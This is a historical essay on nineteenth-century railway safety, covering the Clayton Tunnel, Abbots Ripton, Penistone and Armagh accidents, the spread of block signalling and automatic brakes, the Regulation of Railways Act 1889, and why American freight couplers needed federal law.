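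Killick did not know the second train had stopped. Brown, the man at the north end, had already reported the first train out, and Killick asked whether the train was out, meaning the second. Brown thought he was still asking about the first and answered yes. Killick cleared his signal and waved the third train into the tunnel with a white flag. It hit the second train about 200 yards inside, killing 23 people and injuring 176. Brown admitted giving the answer but said he gave it after the collision. Tyler did not believe him, partly because Killick would hardly have cleared the signal without that answer.

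Tyler blamed the company's arrangements more than either man. One telegraph needle served both tracks, so the signalmen could not leave it pointing to "train on line" and had to remember which trains were in the tunnel. They kept no written record. Both had just begun a 24-hour shift, which they had arranged between themselves to get alternate Sundays off. Tyler recommended a separate needle for each track, which the signalman would pin in position while a train was in the section, and a third needle for any other messages. He also wanted record books and space intervals all the way from Brighton. He thought the company could move the two men at the tunnel to more useful positions and would probably need no more signalmen, so the cost of extra staff was a poor reason for delay, at least at Clayton.

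Tyler also noticed that the Brighton company set an example to others in interlocking, which its foreman Saxby had patented. A company could be ahead in one kind of safety equipment and behind in another. The tunnel telegraph had worked for eight or nine years without an accident, and he thought this was why nobody had improved it.

According to a modern commentary published with Tyler's report, the company did not act at the time on his recommendation of absolute block. The company had argued that better mechanical safeguards would make its men less alert, and pointed out that a mechanical safeguard had failed in this accident. Prosecutors charged the assistant station master with manslaughter for sending the trains off too close together, but a jury threw out the case.

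Tyler took the worry about alertness seriously and had never recommended self-acting signals for general use, because men who expected them to work might not notice when they failed. His own proposal avoided this problem by requiring a signalman to set the needles for every train. The immediate effect of the Clayton accident was to strengthen an argument Tyler had been making since at least 1856, when he reported that a five-minute interval between trains was inadequate for public safety. Later block instruments showed a fixed indication for each track, as he had wanted.

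### Abbots Ripton, 1876

The Great Northern Railway used the block system on its main line between Peterborough and Huntingdon, and people considered the line exemplary. Its signals normally stood at clear. To show danger, a signalman moved a lever that slackened a wire, and a counterweight raised the signal arm. At night a white lamp meant clear, and the arm moved a red glass in front of it to show danger.

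On the evening of 21 January 1876, during a blizzard, snow and ice held the signal arms and wires down. The signalman at Holme moved his levers to danger to stop a slow coal train, so that he could put it into a siding and let the Scotch express overtake it. The lamps stayed white, which meant clear, and the coal train went past. The Holme signalman assumed that the driver had ignored the signals. The train ran on for nearly six miles to Abbots Ripton, where the signalman directed it into another siding.

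The coal train had almost cleared the main line when the express hit it at 6.44 at over 40 miles an hour. The signalman at the box before Abbots Ripton had set his levers to danger, but the express driver had seen only white lights since Peterborough. The wreckage also blocked the track in the other direction. The Abbots Ripton signalman then spent eight minutes trying to telegraph Huntingdon for help, while the man at the other end refused to take a message that did not begin with the correct code. The signalman finally sent the emergency bell signal to the nearest box seconds after an express to Leeds had passed it. Most of the 13 deaths probably occurred when that train ran into the wreckage.

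A coroner's jury concluded that the block system had proved ineffective. The official court of inquiry called this a confusion of ideas, because no way of working trains is safe if the signals show something different from what the signalman has set. The inquiry was right about the telegraph, which had not given a false "line clear". But the jury also had a point, because confidence in the signals was one reason expresses were running at full speed through a blizzard, and the inquiry itself criticised the company for allowing it.

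Experienced signalmen and track workers told the inquiry that snow had held signal arms down before, and that they freed the arms by working them up and down. Senior managers denied any earlier trouble, either because they did not know about it or because they would not admit it.

The inquiry recommended keeping signals at danger unless a train needed to pass. An arm that stuck would then stop trains, whereas at Abbots Ripton a stuck arm had let them through. British railways adopted the recommendation as normal practice. The Great Northern also fitted a new type of signal whose arm pivoted in the middle, so that snow would weigh equally on both sides. Later, companies changed the colour for clear from white to green, because a signal with a broken red glass shows white. The Board could not order any of these changes. Companies may have been more willing to make them because the accident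 had killed people on one of the best-equipped lines in the country, with a director and the deputy chairman of the Great Northern aboard the express.

### Why British companies came round

According to Byles, railway officials objected that the block system would hold up traffic, make drivers feel less responsible, and introduce new dangers. The system also meant paying signalmen at every additional box.

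The complaint about delay was reasonable while sections ran from one station to the next. If two stations are six miles apart, a train travelling at 30 miles an hour occupies the section for 12 minutes, so no more than five trains an hour can pass. A five-minute interval would allow twelve. But if the company builds two more signal boxes between the stations, each section is two miles long and a train clears it in four minutes, which allows up to fifteen. (The real number would be lower, because the signalmen need time to exchange messages and a driver needs warning before he reaches a stop signal.)

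Some companies tried to avoid the delay by letting a second train into an occupied section after a set time. Byles says this inevitably caused accidents, which people blamed on the block system. It was better to build more signal boxes wherever traffic justified them, and companies that did so found they could carry more than before.

Railway companies badly needed more capacity. According to Ville (2004), in *Construction of the rail network in Britain, 1830-1900*, passenger numbers rose from 322 million in 1870 to 1,115 million in 1900, and freight rose from 167 million to 420 million tons. The network's length grew by only about 40 per cent. Companies also laid extra tracks beside their busiest lines, which route length does not include, but this cost much more than building signal boxes.

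The block system spread through Britain and Ireland roughly as follows, almost entirely before any company had to comply with an order.

| Date | Extent of block working | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 | South Eastern introduces a simple absolute block | Greenwich Industrial History |
| 1861 | Brighton company uses it on about 20 of 53 miles between London and Brighton | Tyler |
| About 1870 | Main lines of the leading companies | Byles |
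| 1884 | All of the Metropolitan and District lines in London | Hansard |
| End of 1885 | 9,583 of 10,479 miles of double track (91 per cent) | Mundella |
| End of 1890 | Great Northern of Ireland still has only 14 per cent of its double track under absolute block | Hansard |

The main lines adopted block signalling during the 1860s, before the Board of Trade had regular figures on it. Some companies wanted a looser version. In August 1869, the Board's President, John Bright, told the Commons that it was looking into a modification proposed by the London and North Western, one of the largest companies. In 1872 Lord Buckhurst asked the Lords for returns on block working, because the inspectors' reports mentioned it so often as a safeguard.

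The Irish Statute Book's *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, & C.) 1873* reproduces the forms for the compulsory returns of 1873. The forms separated lines on the absolute block from lines that used the telegraph in some other way, so a company with a permissive system was not supposed to count it as absolute, though some returns were false. For interlocking, companies had to count the places where another line, a siding or a crossover met a passenger line, and say how many satisfied the inspectors.

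Interlocking spread at about the same time as block working. Byles dates the general adoption of both on main lines to around 1870, and says that neither became universal until after the 1889 Act. Railways that were slow to adopt one were often slow to adopt the other. Hansard records that the Great Northern of Ireland, which used absolute block on a smaller share of its line than any other sizeable railway in the United Kingdom, had interlocked the levers at 125 of 473 places by the end of 1890.

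Most early adopters of block signalling stood to gain from the extra capacity. Joseph Chamberlain told the Commons in 1884 that the Metropolitan and the District, which shared a crowded circle of track in London, worked entirely on absolute block. They probably could not have run such a service safely on time intervals. The poor lines still without block working in 1885 were unlikely to fill the extra capacity. Commercial gain could explain this pattern, but so could safety and regulation, since the busiest lines also had the most collisions to fear and the most new works for inspectors to approve.

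### A slower start in the United States

The first American block signalling seems to have begun in 1863 or 1864 on the line from Philadelphia to Trenton, after a train ran into the back of another carrying soldiers home from the Civil War. The Pennsylvania Railroad took over this line and its neighbours in 1872, when 90 miles had the system. For years the Pennsylvania was the only American company using signalmen to work a block system, and few others did so before about 1885.

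American inventors instead developed automatic signals, which did not need a signalman. The Eastern Railroad had them on 16 miles near Boston in 1871, the year of its collision at Revere. In 1879 the Fitchburg Railroad installed the track circuit, which runs an electric current through the rails. A train's wheels divert the current from a magnet beside the line, and the magnet then releases the signal, which moves to danger. The signal also goes to danger if a wire breaks or the battery fails. But these signals were expensive, and only companies with heavy, profitable traffic thought them worth buying.

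In June 1906 Congress told the Interstate Commerce Commission to investigate block signals and recommend legislation. The Interstate Commerce Commission asked every railway for figures and found 48,743 miles under some form of block working that September, including 6,827 miles with automatic signals. This was a little over a fifth of the country's railway mileage, and much of it was recent. The Commission thought that advice to adopt the system had had little influence on general practice before 1890. In Britain, by contrast, the main lines had adopted it by about 1870. (The British figure of 91 per cent covers only double track, whereas most American lines were single.)

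Much of the difference came from traffic density. A British company had frequent trains and stations close together, so many of its signal boxes would be at places where it already employed staff. An American company might have long stretches with no station, and it often closed its small stations at night. Keeping a telegraph operator on duty overnight at each one would have added to the wage bill without bringing in customers for more trains. Leaving a long time interval between trains also worked fairly well when there were few of them.

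Schwantes, in *Can All Be As Safe By Any Other System?*, finds that American managers also defended their methods as cheaper and more flexible than foreign ones, and resented the suggestion that their methods were at fault. Schwantes argues that they failed to improve safety until state and federal governments began regulating them directly. This is too strong for block signalling, since companies had equipped nearly 50,000 miles by 1906 without a federal law requiring it. A company could also install it very quickly once it decided to act. The Lake Shore and Michigan Southern added 1,137 miles in 1906 alone.

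### Did it pay?

The cost depended mostly on how many new staff a company needed. The Commission's figures for three ways of doing it were:

| Method | Cost to install | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Telegraph block worked by existing station operators | About $30 a mile for a wire, and up to $75 for a signal at each station | Small; one railway added less than 5 per cent to its operators' wages |
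| Telegraph block with new signal boxes every three miles | About $167 a mile | $400 to $500 a mile |
| Automatic signals on double track | $1,500 to $3,000 a mile | $75 to $125 for each signal |

New signal boxes would have been a serious expense for a railway with little traffic. On a line that earned $2,500 a mile from passengers each year, running them would have taken 16 to 20 per cent of that income. Of the 29 American railways without block signals that reported their traffic to the Commission, only two earned more than $2,500 a mile from passengers. However, they could have chosen the cheaper form of block signalling. It gave less protection at stations, and companies using it often let freight trains follow one another into a section, but it kept other trains from running into passenger trains between stations.

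A busy railway could expect much more in return. The Commission calculated that trains could safely follow each other within two minutes under a well-run block system, compared with five to ten minutes without one, so the company could put off the far larger expense of laying more track. The company also saved money on collisions. One railway reported that collisions cost it 45 per cent less in 1906 than in 1896, although its traffic had grown a great deal. The manager of another large railway said that automatic signals were among the best investments his company had made.

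These reports came from companies that had chosen to install the system, mostly where they expected it to pay, so they do not show that it would have paid everywhere. Many managers would not give definite results. Some said their records were incomplete, though the Commission suspected that a few were hiding how often they let trains into occupied sections. The Commission still concluded that the block system was "decidedly profitable", which is probably true of busy lines but much less certain for quiet ones.

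The safety benefit is easier to see. The Commission counted 160 prominent collisions in the two years to July 1906, which killed 507 people. Thirteen happened under the telegraph block and seven under automatic signals, together an eighth of the total. By then, lines with block signals made up about a fifth of American mileage and carried much of the heaviest traffic, so they seem to have been considerably safer than the rest.

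American lines with block signalling could have been safer still if companies had spent more on staff. The Commission attributed all thirteen collisions under the telegraph block to signalmen's negligence or misconduct. A typical American signalman was young, had learned the job from a colleague in six months to two years, and worked twelve hours a day, seven days a week. His British counterpart had usually been a signalman for five to twenty-five years, after a long apprenticeship in a signal box. Collisions were rare on British lines, even though most had no electrical locks to prevent a signalman's mistakes.

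Except on lines with hardly any passengers, the only reason any American manager gave for not adopting the block system was "financial inability". The Commission did not think this explained most of the delay. It described companies putting off the expense for as long as they could, encouraged by long periods without a fatal collision. Some that had called the system too expensive found the money soon after a collision on their own line. This suggests they could have afforded it earlier, although managers also had more reason to spend the money once they had seen what another collision might cost.

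In its 1907 report, as in earlier years, the Commission recommended that Congress gradually make block working compulsory on passenger lines. The Block Signal and Train Control Board (1909), a group of experts that the Commission appointed in July 1907, endorsed the proposal. It exempted only lines with fewer than six trains a week in each direction. The law would therefore have made many railways with no use for the extra capacity pay for safety alone.

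## Why did Britain make automatic brakes compulsory only in 1889?

By 1877 the Board of Trade had told the railway companies what a good train brake should do, and official trials had found one that met the requirements. Parliament did not give the Board power to make such brakes compulsory until 1889. In the meantime the companies argued about which brake to buy, and ministers at first hoped that publicity would persuade them to adopt a suitable one, as it seemed to have done with signals.

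### Four kinds of brake

Men working separate hand brakes did not always act together. Arthur Peel, a former Board of Trade minister, gave the Commons an example in 1879, according to Hansard. In 1877 a London and North Western train travelling at 40 miles an hour had 1,500 yards' warning of a 30-yard gap in the rails, but still ran into it at six miles an hour. Afterwards some of its tyres were hot, some lukewarm and some cold, which showed that the four men working the brakes had applied them at different times.

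A continuous brake lets the driver brake the whole train from the engine. The simple vacuum brake, which was popular because it was cheap, had a pipe running the length of the train. To stop, the driver used a jet of steam to draw air out of the pipe, and the pressure of the outside air then pushed the brakes on. But if a coupling broke and the pipe parted, air got in, the brakes came off, and the driver could not reapply them on the carriages that had broken away.

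With the automatic vacuum brake, the driver instead kept a vacuum in the pipe for the whole journey to hold the brakes off, and let air in to apply them. A broken pipe also let air in, so if the train divided, both parts braked by themselves.

George Westinghouse's brake used compressed air. *Railway Wonders of the World* dates his first version to 1869 and the automatic one to 1872. In the automatic version, each carriage had its own reservoir of compressed air, and a valve let this air into the brake whenever the pressure in the train pipe fell, whether the driver had lowered it or the pipe had broken. The brakes on detached carriages were hard to release by mistake. To release them, the guard had to either recouple the train or open an emergency valve, according to Teknisk Kulturarv's *All About Inventions*, an old popular book on a Danish history site.

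| Brake | How the driver applies it | What happens to the rear carriages if the train divides |
|---|---|---|
| Hand | Whistles to the guards | They run on unless a guard riding there stops them |
| Simple vacuum | Draws air out of the pipe | The brake comes off, and the driver cannot reapply it |
| Automatic vacuum | Lets air into the pipe | The brake goes on by itself |
| Westinghouse automatic | Lets compressed air out of the pipe | The brake goes on by itself |

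### The Newark trials

The Board had told the companies as early as 1858 that most trains had too little brake power. A Royal Commission on railway accidents, which began work in 1874, found that drivers and guards could only guess at stopping distances, so it held trials near Newark, on the Midland Railway, in 1875. In Adams's account (Catskill Archive, *The Battle of the Brakes*), two engineers, helped by a party of soldiers, tested eight brakes in about seventy runs over six days. Each brake had its own train of a locomotive and thirteen carriages.

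Ordinary expresses did much worse than railway officials had expected, needing 800 to 1,200 yards to stop from 45 to 48 miles an hour. The Westinghouse automatic brake did best, and the commission used the results to set a standard that a train on level track should be able to stop from 50 miles an hour within 275 yards. Stopping distance rises roughly with the square of the speed, so the commission allowed 100 yards at 30 miles an hour and 400 yards at 60. By this rule a train at 47 miles an hour should stop in about 250 yards, while the average at Newark with hand brakes alone was 1,120 yards.

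A brake also had to act quickly. At 60 miles an hour a train covers almost 30 yards a second, so a brake that takes three seconds to come on adds nearly 90 yards to the stopping distance. Harrison, an engineer on the commission, used figures like these to explain why the Board wanted brakes to be "instantaneous".

In February 1877 the commission reported and recommended a law requiring every train to have enough brake power to stop within 500 yards in all circumstances. The distance was longer than the trial standard to allow for wet rails and steep lines. The commission also recommended wider powers for the Board, but Parliament acted on neither proposal.

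### The battle of the brakes

The Board tried persuasion again. On 30 August 1877 it sent the companies a circular complaining that they had apparently not even tried to agree on what a good continuous brake needed. It set out five requirements of its own:

1. The brake should be efficient and instantaneous, and drivers or guards should be able to apply it without difficulty.
2. In an accident, it should apply itself instantly.
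3. The crew should be able to put it on and take it off easily, on the engine and on every vehicle.
4. The company should use it regularly in daily working.
5. Its materials should be durable and easy to maintain.

Adams thought this description came close to specifying the Westinghouse brake, since at most one other brake met every requirement. Smith's vacuum brake, the leading simple vacuum type, did not meet three of them. But managers found it easy to understand and directors liked its price, and by 1879 it was about twice as common as the Westinghouse. In the second half of 1878, companies fitted continuous brakes to 1,200 more of their roughly 32,000 carriages, and 530 of these received Smith's.

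Different brake systems did not work together. When a carriage passed onto the line of a company with another kind of brake, the crew had to go back to hand brakes. The Midland was using six kinds in 1879. Channing told the Commons that by 1886 some companies had paid to put two or even three brakes on the same vehicle.

Many of the people giving advice had money at stake. Adams says companies were buying brakes that their own officers had invented or partly owned. Tyler, who had argued for automatic brakes as an inspector, gave a paper on continuous brakes after he retired and ended it by announcing that he was considering an offer to join Westinghouse's company. One engineer in the audience called the paper "an elaborate puff". Tyler took the job. Companies that disliked the Board's advice now had an excuse to discount it, although the Newark results did not depend on Tyler's opinion.

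The London and North Western resisted the most. Its locomotive superintendent, Webb, had improved and partly owned a brake that did not meet the requirements. By June 1879 the company had fitted it to 2,052 carriages, more than any other company reported having with any brake. After an accident near Warrington, the Board warned the directors that "a heavy personal responsibility" would rest on them if a better brake could have prevented the next one. The company replied politely and kept using its brake. Its chairman, Moon, told shareholders that no man in his senses would risk a train with a self-acting brake.

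Other directors of the company put this more carefully. Hick, an engineer of long experience, told the Commons in 1879 that any automatic machinery might have a hidden flaw, and that he would rather rely on a skilled man watching it. Even supporters of automatic brakes agreed that the brakes sometimes failed. But automatic brakes were designed to stop the train if a pipe broke, whereas a simple vacuum brake with a broken pipe did nothing.

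### Why ministers waited

The 1879 debate was about whether to end this argument by law. Baxter, the MP for Montrose, wanted the government to set a deadline for fitting suitable brakes to every passenger vehicle. He said that the Board had investigated 1,234 accidents between 1870 and 1876, and that better brakes might have prevented or lessened 952 of them. These were the inspectors' judgments, and "lessened" is a broad term, but nobody in the debate offered a different figure.

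Railway MPs answered that the companies were still experimenting. Colonel Makins said that fitting an automatic brake to all his company's vehicles would cost £75,000 to £80,000. He added that his company had ordered one but could not get the makers to deliver, and that the makers would double their prices once the law left their customers no choice. Tennant, a director, recalled that under the Act of 1868 on communication between passengers and crew, the Board had approved one device, the companies had adopted it, and the Board had then withdrawn its approval, which left the Act without effect. Knowles argued that continuous brakes mattered much less on lines with good block signalling.

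Viscount Sandon, the President of the Board of Trade, largely accepted Baxter's case. He agreed with his inspectors that continuous brakes might have prevented three quarters of the accidents over a period of years. He also thought it "only human nature" for directors to avoid telling shareholders that a dividend would fall to pay for brakes. But he refused to legislate because he thought companies would treat a legal minimum as the most they needed to do, and that enforcing it would take a great many inspectors.

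Sandon preferred to rely on publicity because it seemed to have worked for signalling. In 1873, when Parliament first required returns on signalling, ten leading companies had between 16 and 77 per cent of their lines on the absolute block. By the end of 1878 the range was 67 to 94 per cent. An Act of 1878 had just required similar returns on brakes, and he wanted to give that Act time to work.

Signalling was probably a poor guide to how companies would treat brakes. The block system let a busy company run more trains, but replacing one continuous brake with a safer one brought in little extra traffic. It also meant scrapping equipment the company had just bought, so each year of fitting the wrong brakes made a change more expensive. Baxter had heard that some companies had stopped fitting brakes because they expected a law and did not want to choose the wrong kind. If so, the government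 was delaying the adoption of brakes by hinting at a law and then not passing it.

Publicity did eventually persuade many English companies to fit the required brakes. In June 1889, according to Hansard, Channing gave the Commons figures that the minister broadly confirmed. In England, 18 per cent of the rolling stock had no continuous brake and another 22 per cent had one that did not meet the requirements, which leaves about 60 per cent that did. In Scotland, 40 per cent had no continuous brake. The four main Irish companies had automatic brakes on one engine and six other vehicles between them.

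### Penistone, 1884

An accident in 1884 had already shown the danger of the simple vacuum brake. On 16 July an express from Manchester to London was running downhill near Penistone, at what its driver thought was 45 to 50 miles an hour, when an axle on the engine broke. He heard "something like a crack in the motion", according to his evidence in Railway Work, Life & Death's *The Bullhouse Railway Accident*. The engine, tender and a horse-box stayed on the rails, but the coupling behind the horse-box parted, according to a contemporary account in Grace's Guide. The driver could no longer brake the carriages behind it. The accident killed 24 people and injured 62.

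Major Marindin, who investigated for the Board, wrote that the value of automatic action in such a case "can hardly be contested". He also pointed out, as Hansard records, that the Board had no power to insist on it. A government bill introduced that May would have let the Board order continuous brakes "of some pattern approved by the Board", but neither it nor Channing's bill of 1886 became law.

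In 1886 nearly half of the London and North Western's rolling stock still had the old brake. Channing said the company was fitting the other half with a vacuum brake much like the one that had failed at Penistone. Plunket, one of the company's directors, called the vacuum brake the best yet invented. Other companies used both good and bad brakes. According to a question in Hansard that September, the Lancashire and Yorkshire had 998 vehicles with automatic brakes and 1,488 with non-automatic ones. In an accident near Southport in 1882, one of the company's automatic brakes had stopped the part of the train still on the rails within seventy yards.

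Adams had predicted in 1879 that "some not-to-be forgotten catastrophe of the first magnitude" would put an end to non-automatic continuous brakes if companies did not give them up first. He thought these brakes were dangerous partly because they were so reliable. People trusted a brake that worked 99 times out of 100, and when it failed, luck would usually, but not always, prevent a disaster.

### Armagh, 12 June 1889

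The disaster came ten years later, on a Sunday school excursion from Armagh to the seaside at Warrenpoint. About 940 people, roughly two thirds of them children, travelled with the Great Northern Railway of Ireland. Hutchinson investigated the disaster, and his report for the Board of Trade, *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889*, describes it almost minute by minute.

The company's locomotive department had expected a train of thirteen vehicles and chosen an engine with little power to spare. It also sent a driver, Thomas McGrath, who had been driving for two years and had never driven on that line. The train left Armagh with fifteen vehicles. McGrath had objected, and said the station-master told him that other drivers did not grumble. James Elliott, the chief clerk in charge of the excursion, arranged for the engine of the next train to push from behind, but cancelled this when McGrath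 said he could manage.

The line out of Armagh climbs for more than three miles, mostly at 1 in 75. The excursion left at 10.15 and stopped at 10.33, about 200 yards from the top. An ordinary passenger train was due to leave Armagh at 10.35 on the same single track. The company spaced trains there by time interval and required only ten minutes between passenger trains, so the staff at Armagh let the second train leave, unaware that the excursion had stopped.

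Elliott decided to divide the train. The engine would take the first five vehicles to a siding at Hamilton's Bawn, about a mile and a half ahead, and come back for the other ten. When a guard disconnected the brake pipe, the vacuum brake came off the ten vehicles being left behind. Only the hand brake in the rear van and a few stones under the wheels held them on the slope.

To get started, McGrath let the engine roll back a foot or so, and the front part of the train bumped the rear. The carriages crushed the stones and pressed back against the van, which began to move. Its guard, Henry, was on the ground putting down more stones. He climbed in and tried to tighten the brake with the help of two passengers, but could not turn it any further.

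The ten vehicles ran back about a mile and a half and reached perhaps 40 miles an hour. The driver of the ordinary train saw them coming through a cutting and had slowed to about five miles an hour when they hit his engine. The collision destroyed the last three carriages of the excursion and threw most of the wreckage down a high embankment. Hutchinson counted 78 dead, 22 of them fifteen or younger, and 260 injured. Historians usually give the final toll as 80.

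Two more collisions nearly followed. The ordinary train also had the simple vacuum brake, and when the impact broke the train apart, both pieces started rolling back towards Armagh. The driver and guard stopped them with hand brakes.

### What Hutchinson blamed

Hutchinson held Elliott most responsible. He should have tested the van's brake before anyone uncoupled the train, and he should have kept Henry at the brake handle instead of sending him out to find stones. The company's rules barred a guard with a heavy train from leaving his van until he was sure his brake would hold it. They also required someone to go back 1,200 yards to stop any following train, but nobody had yet done so.

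Dividing the train would not even have saved time. Hutchinson calculated that moving both parts to Hamilton's Bawn would have taken at least twenty minutes, so the excursion could not have left there before 10.55. If Elliott had waited for the ordinary train to push him over the top, he would have arrived at about the same time.

Ten days after the accident, Hutchinson ran an experiment with the same engine and a very similar train. An experienced driver took it up the hill at a steady 15 miles an hour, so McGrath had probably managed the engine badly. Hutchinson then had the train divided and bumped as before. The van's hand brake held all ten vehicles without any stones under the wheels. Hutchinson concluded that either Henry had not fully applied the brake on the day of the accident, or a passenger crowded into his compartment had turned the handle while Henry was outside. He could not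 tell which, and gave Henry the benefit of the doubt.

The experiment showed that the equipment was good enough if everyone used it properly, but Hutchinson did not think this excused the company. He wrote that an automatic brake would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. The brake on the ten carriages would have gone on when the guard parted the pipe, or stayed on if it was on already, and a bump from the engine would not have moved them. Elliott's mistakes would then have delayed the passengers without killing anyone.

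Hutchinson claimed less for the block system. It would not have stopped the carriages from running away, but it would have kept the ordinary train in Armagh station until the excursion had cleared the section. The runaways would have slowed on the gentler slope and level track near the station, then hit either a stationary engine or the buffers in the goods yard. He thought this would have made the collision much less serious, and asked whether Parliament should make the block system compulsory on old lines, as it already was on new ones.

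Hansard records that in July 1889 the President of the Board of Trade, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, confirmed that the Great Northern of Ireland worked only 23 of its 518 miles on the block system and had no engine or carriage with a brake that met the Board's requirements. The Newry and Armagh line had opened in 1864, before the Board required block working on new lines.

The company had been warned. According to Hansard, the Board had sent its 1877 circular to the Irish companies. In 1878 a Great Northern train split in two and the portions collided. Hutchinson investigated that accident too, and told the company that an automatic brake would have prevented it. The company replied that it was only trying out the simple vacuum brake, but it was still using that brake eleven years later. Even so, Elliott was the one who stood trial for manslaughter. The first jury could not agree on a verdict,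 and a second acquitted him.

### Seventy-nine days

On 18 June, six days after the accident, Hicks Beach told the Commons that he would try to legislate that session if Hutchinson found that an automatic brake would have made a difference. The government had promised not to introduce any more controversial bills that summer, so he needed one that hardly anyone would oppose.

Hicks Beach's first bill was too ambitious. It covered the block system, couplings on goods wagons, and bridges to replace level crossings. On 23 July he reported "very large and persistent opposition" to the coupling clauses and offered to remove them. A single MP's objection was enough to postpone the second reading. Hicks Beach withdrew the bill and on 30 July introduced a narrower one without the coupling clauses. Several MPs pointed out that this left out the reform that would have helped railway workers most.

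Hansard shows that little opposition remained by the second reading on 2 August, and nobody defended non-automatic brakes. Hicks Beach read out Hutchinson's findings on the brake and the block system, although the Board had not published the report because of the criminal charges. At one point somebody noticed that fewer than forty members were present, and the Speaker had to count the House. The bill passed the Commons on 12 August and received royal assent on 30 August, 79 days after the accident.

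Armagh explains the timing, but the bill may also have passed easily because it required less change than a similar bill would have in 1879. Most English rolling stock already had suitable brakes. The larger companies had stopped arguing about the principle, and the law would mainly affect those that had not kept up. In the Lords, Lord Balfour presented the bill as further pressure on "backward" companies.

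Section 1 of the Regulation of Railways Act 1889 let the Board order any company, within a set time, to do three things:

- adopt the block system on any or all of its passenger lines
- interlock the points and signals on them
- provide continuous brakes on all passenger trains, and use them.

The Act therefore required nothing until the Board made an order. Before making one, the Board had to consider how much traffic the railway carried and hear from the company. It could also allow exceptions.

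The brake had to meet five conditions, almost the same as those in the circular of 1877. The main change dealt with Tennant's objection, raised ten years earlier, that no brake could apply itself in every accident, because a wheel or axle might break without damaging the brake. The Act required only that the brake apply itself if there was "any failure in the continuity of its action", such as a parted pipe.

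Murphy, a Dublin MP who spoke for what he called "weak companies", persuaded Hicks Beach to add to the bill a way of paying for the work. Hansard records that a company under an order could borrow the amount the Board certified, at up to 5 per cent, and rank the new lenders equal to or ahead of its existing debenture holders. This helped companies with poor credit at the expense of their existing lenders. In the Lords, the Earl of Morley called this a very strong power, but he accepted it for the sake of public safety and because he presumed that only very poor and small railways would use it.

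### Brunner's objection

John Brunner, a Liberal MP, was the only speaker on 2 August to doubt the whole approach. He welcomed pressure on railway managers from Parliament and the newspapers, but thought it would be very serious if government officials decided which carriage, coupling or brake was the proper one. Passengers and workers would be safer in the long run, he said, if Parliament left these matters "in the hands of those who understand them best".

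Lord Balfour answered this point when he introduced the bill in the Lords on 22 August, though he did not mention Brunner. According to Hansard, he said the Board did not intend to prescribe any brake by name. Several brakes already in regular use met all five conditions, and the Board would accept any that did. The 1884 bill, by contrast, would have let officials approve or reject particular designs.

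This is a good answer on brakes. The conditions came from the Newark trials and years of accident reports, and engineers like Harrison, who had run railways, agreed with them. Brunner's argument also assumed that the people who understood brakes best would choose the best one, but the London and North Western and the Great Northern of Ireland had each had twelve years since the circular to do so. His argument was stronger on couplings, because even Channing thought that the first bill had gone too far in letting the Board enforce particular designs.

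The drawback of leaving the choice to the companies was that the Act did not bring about the single type of brake the Board had wanted, which would have let carriages run anywhere. Railway Wonders of the World's *Stopping Trains by Atmospheric Pressure* lists the Brighton, the Great Eastern and the North Eastern among the companies that used the Westinghouse. The Midland and the Great Northern used the automatic vacuum brake, and the London and North Western eventually did too.

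## Why did the United States require freight brakes and couplers when Britain did not?

Britain's Act of 1889 dealt with passenger trains and did little for the men who coupled goods wagons. The American Safety Appliance Act of 1893 dealt mainly with freight, because American companies had already put air brakes on nearly all their passenger cars. It required freight trains to have brakes the driver could work from the engine, and cars to have automatic couplers, which join on contact.

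### Coupling by hand

Most American freight cars had link-and-pin couplers. An iron bar with a hollow pocket at its tip stuck out from each end of the car. As one car rolled towards another, a brakeman stood between them, guided an oval iron link into the approaching pocket, and dropped a pin through a hole to hold it. If he was slow, the two pockets could crush his hand.

Rolly Martin Country's *To Strike Is No Remedy* (2025), which draws on a Senate hearing of 1890, describes the other dangers. Heavy wooden blocks on the ends of the cars could crush the man's chest. The moving car usually pushed the standing one back two or three feet, so he had to walk along with it or the low brake beam might catch his ankle. He also had to do this at night, in the rain, by the light of an oil lamp.

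Cars from different companies often did not match. According to the Oregon Rail Heritage Foundation, a survey of five railways in 1879 found that the gap between the buffer blocks, where the worker coupling the cars put his body, ranged from 12½ to 28 inches. Links could be straight or bent, and pins round or flat. Some companies issued a wooden stick for guiding the link from a safe distance, and one 1878 rulebook prohibited coupling by hand wherever a stick would work. Crews mostly ignored such rules because using the stick was slower and the companies valued speed.

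Setting the hand brakes from the roofs was dangerous too. Brakemen ran along a narrow board and crossed from car to car while the train was moving, in any weather, and low bridges could knock them off.

Coupling killed about 300 people and injured 6,700 in 1888, according to figures from Mark Aldrich, a historian of American railway accidents, reproduced by the Oregon Rail Heritage Foundation. The Interstate Commerce Commission counted 415 employees killed and 9,431 injured in coupling in the year to June 1891. For 1893, *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) gives 310 deaths and 8,753 injuries among about 180,000 trainmen, which means coupling killed about one trainman in 580 and injured about one in twenty that year.

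### Why no company wanted to go first

Freight cars travelled over many companies' lines so that nobody had to unload and reload the goods at each junction. By 1890, 17 to 45 per cent of a large railway's cars were on other companies' track at any given time. An automatic coupler worked properly only if the next car had a compatible one, so a company that fitted them to its own cars would still have to couple many of those cars by hand.

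To see how this affected the decision to buy, imagine ten railways of equal size whose cars mix completely. Each owns 1,000 cars and makes 500,000 couplings a year in its own yards. Converting a car costs $100, close to the estimate the Senate heard in 1890, so each company would spend $100,000 to convert its fleet. Suppose each automatic coupling saves 10 cents in time, lost pins and injury claims. If one company converts, a tenth of all cars have the new coupler, but only one coupling in a hundred joins two cars that both have it.

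| Company converting | Share of couplings that are automatic, before and after | Extra saving to that company each year | Return on its $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 to 1 per cent | $500 | 0.5 per cent |
| Fifth | 16 to 25 per cent | $4,500 | 4.5 per cent |
| Sixth | 25 to 36 per cent | $5,500 | 5.5 per cent |
| Tenth | 81 to 100 per cent | $9,500 | 9.5 per cent |

At 5 per cent annual interest, the first five companies to convert each lose money, and the last five each gain. Yet if all ten convert together, each saves $50,000 a year and recovers its outlay in two years. Probably nobody converts, because the sixth company would do so only after five others had accepted a loss.

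The first company to switch to the new couplers might make its yards more dangerous, because for years its men would often have to join new couplers to old link-and-pin ones. Witnesses told the Senate that this was considerably more dangerous than joining two old couplers, especially for less experienced men.

Air brakes raised a similar problem. The air pipe had to run unbroken from the engine, so a car without one cut off every car behind it. A company could keep its braked cars together at the front, but that meant sorting the cars whenever it made up a train.

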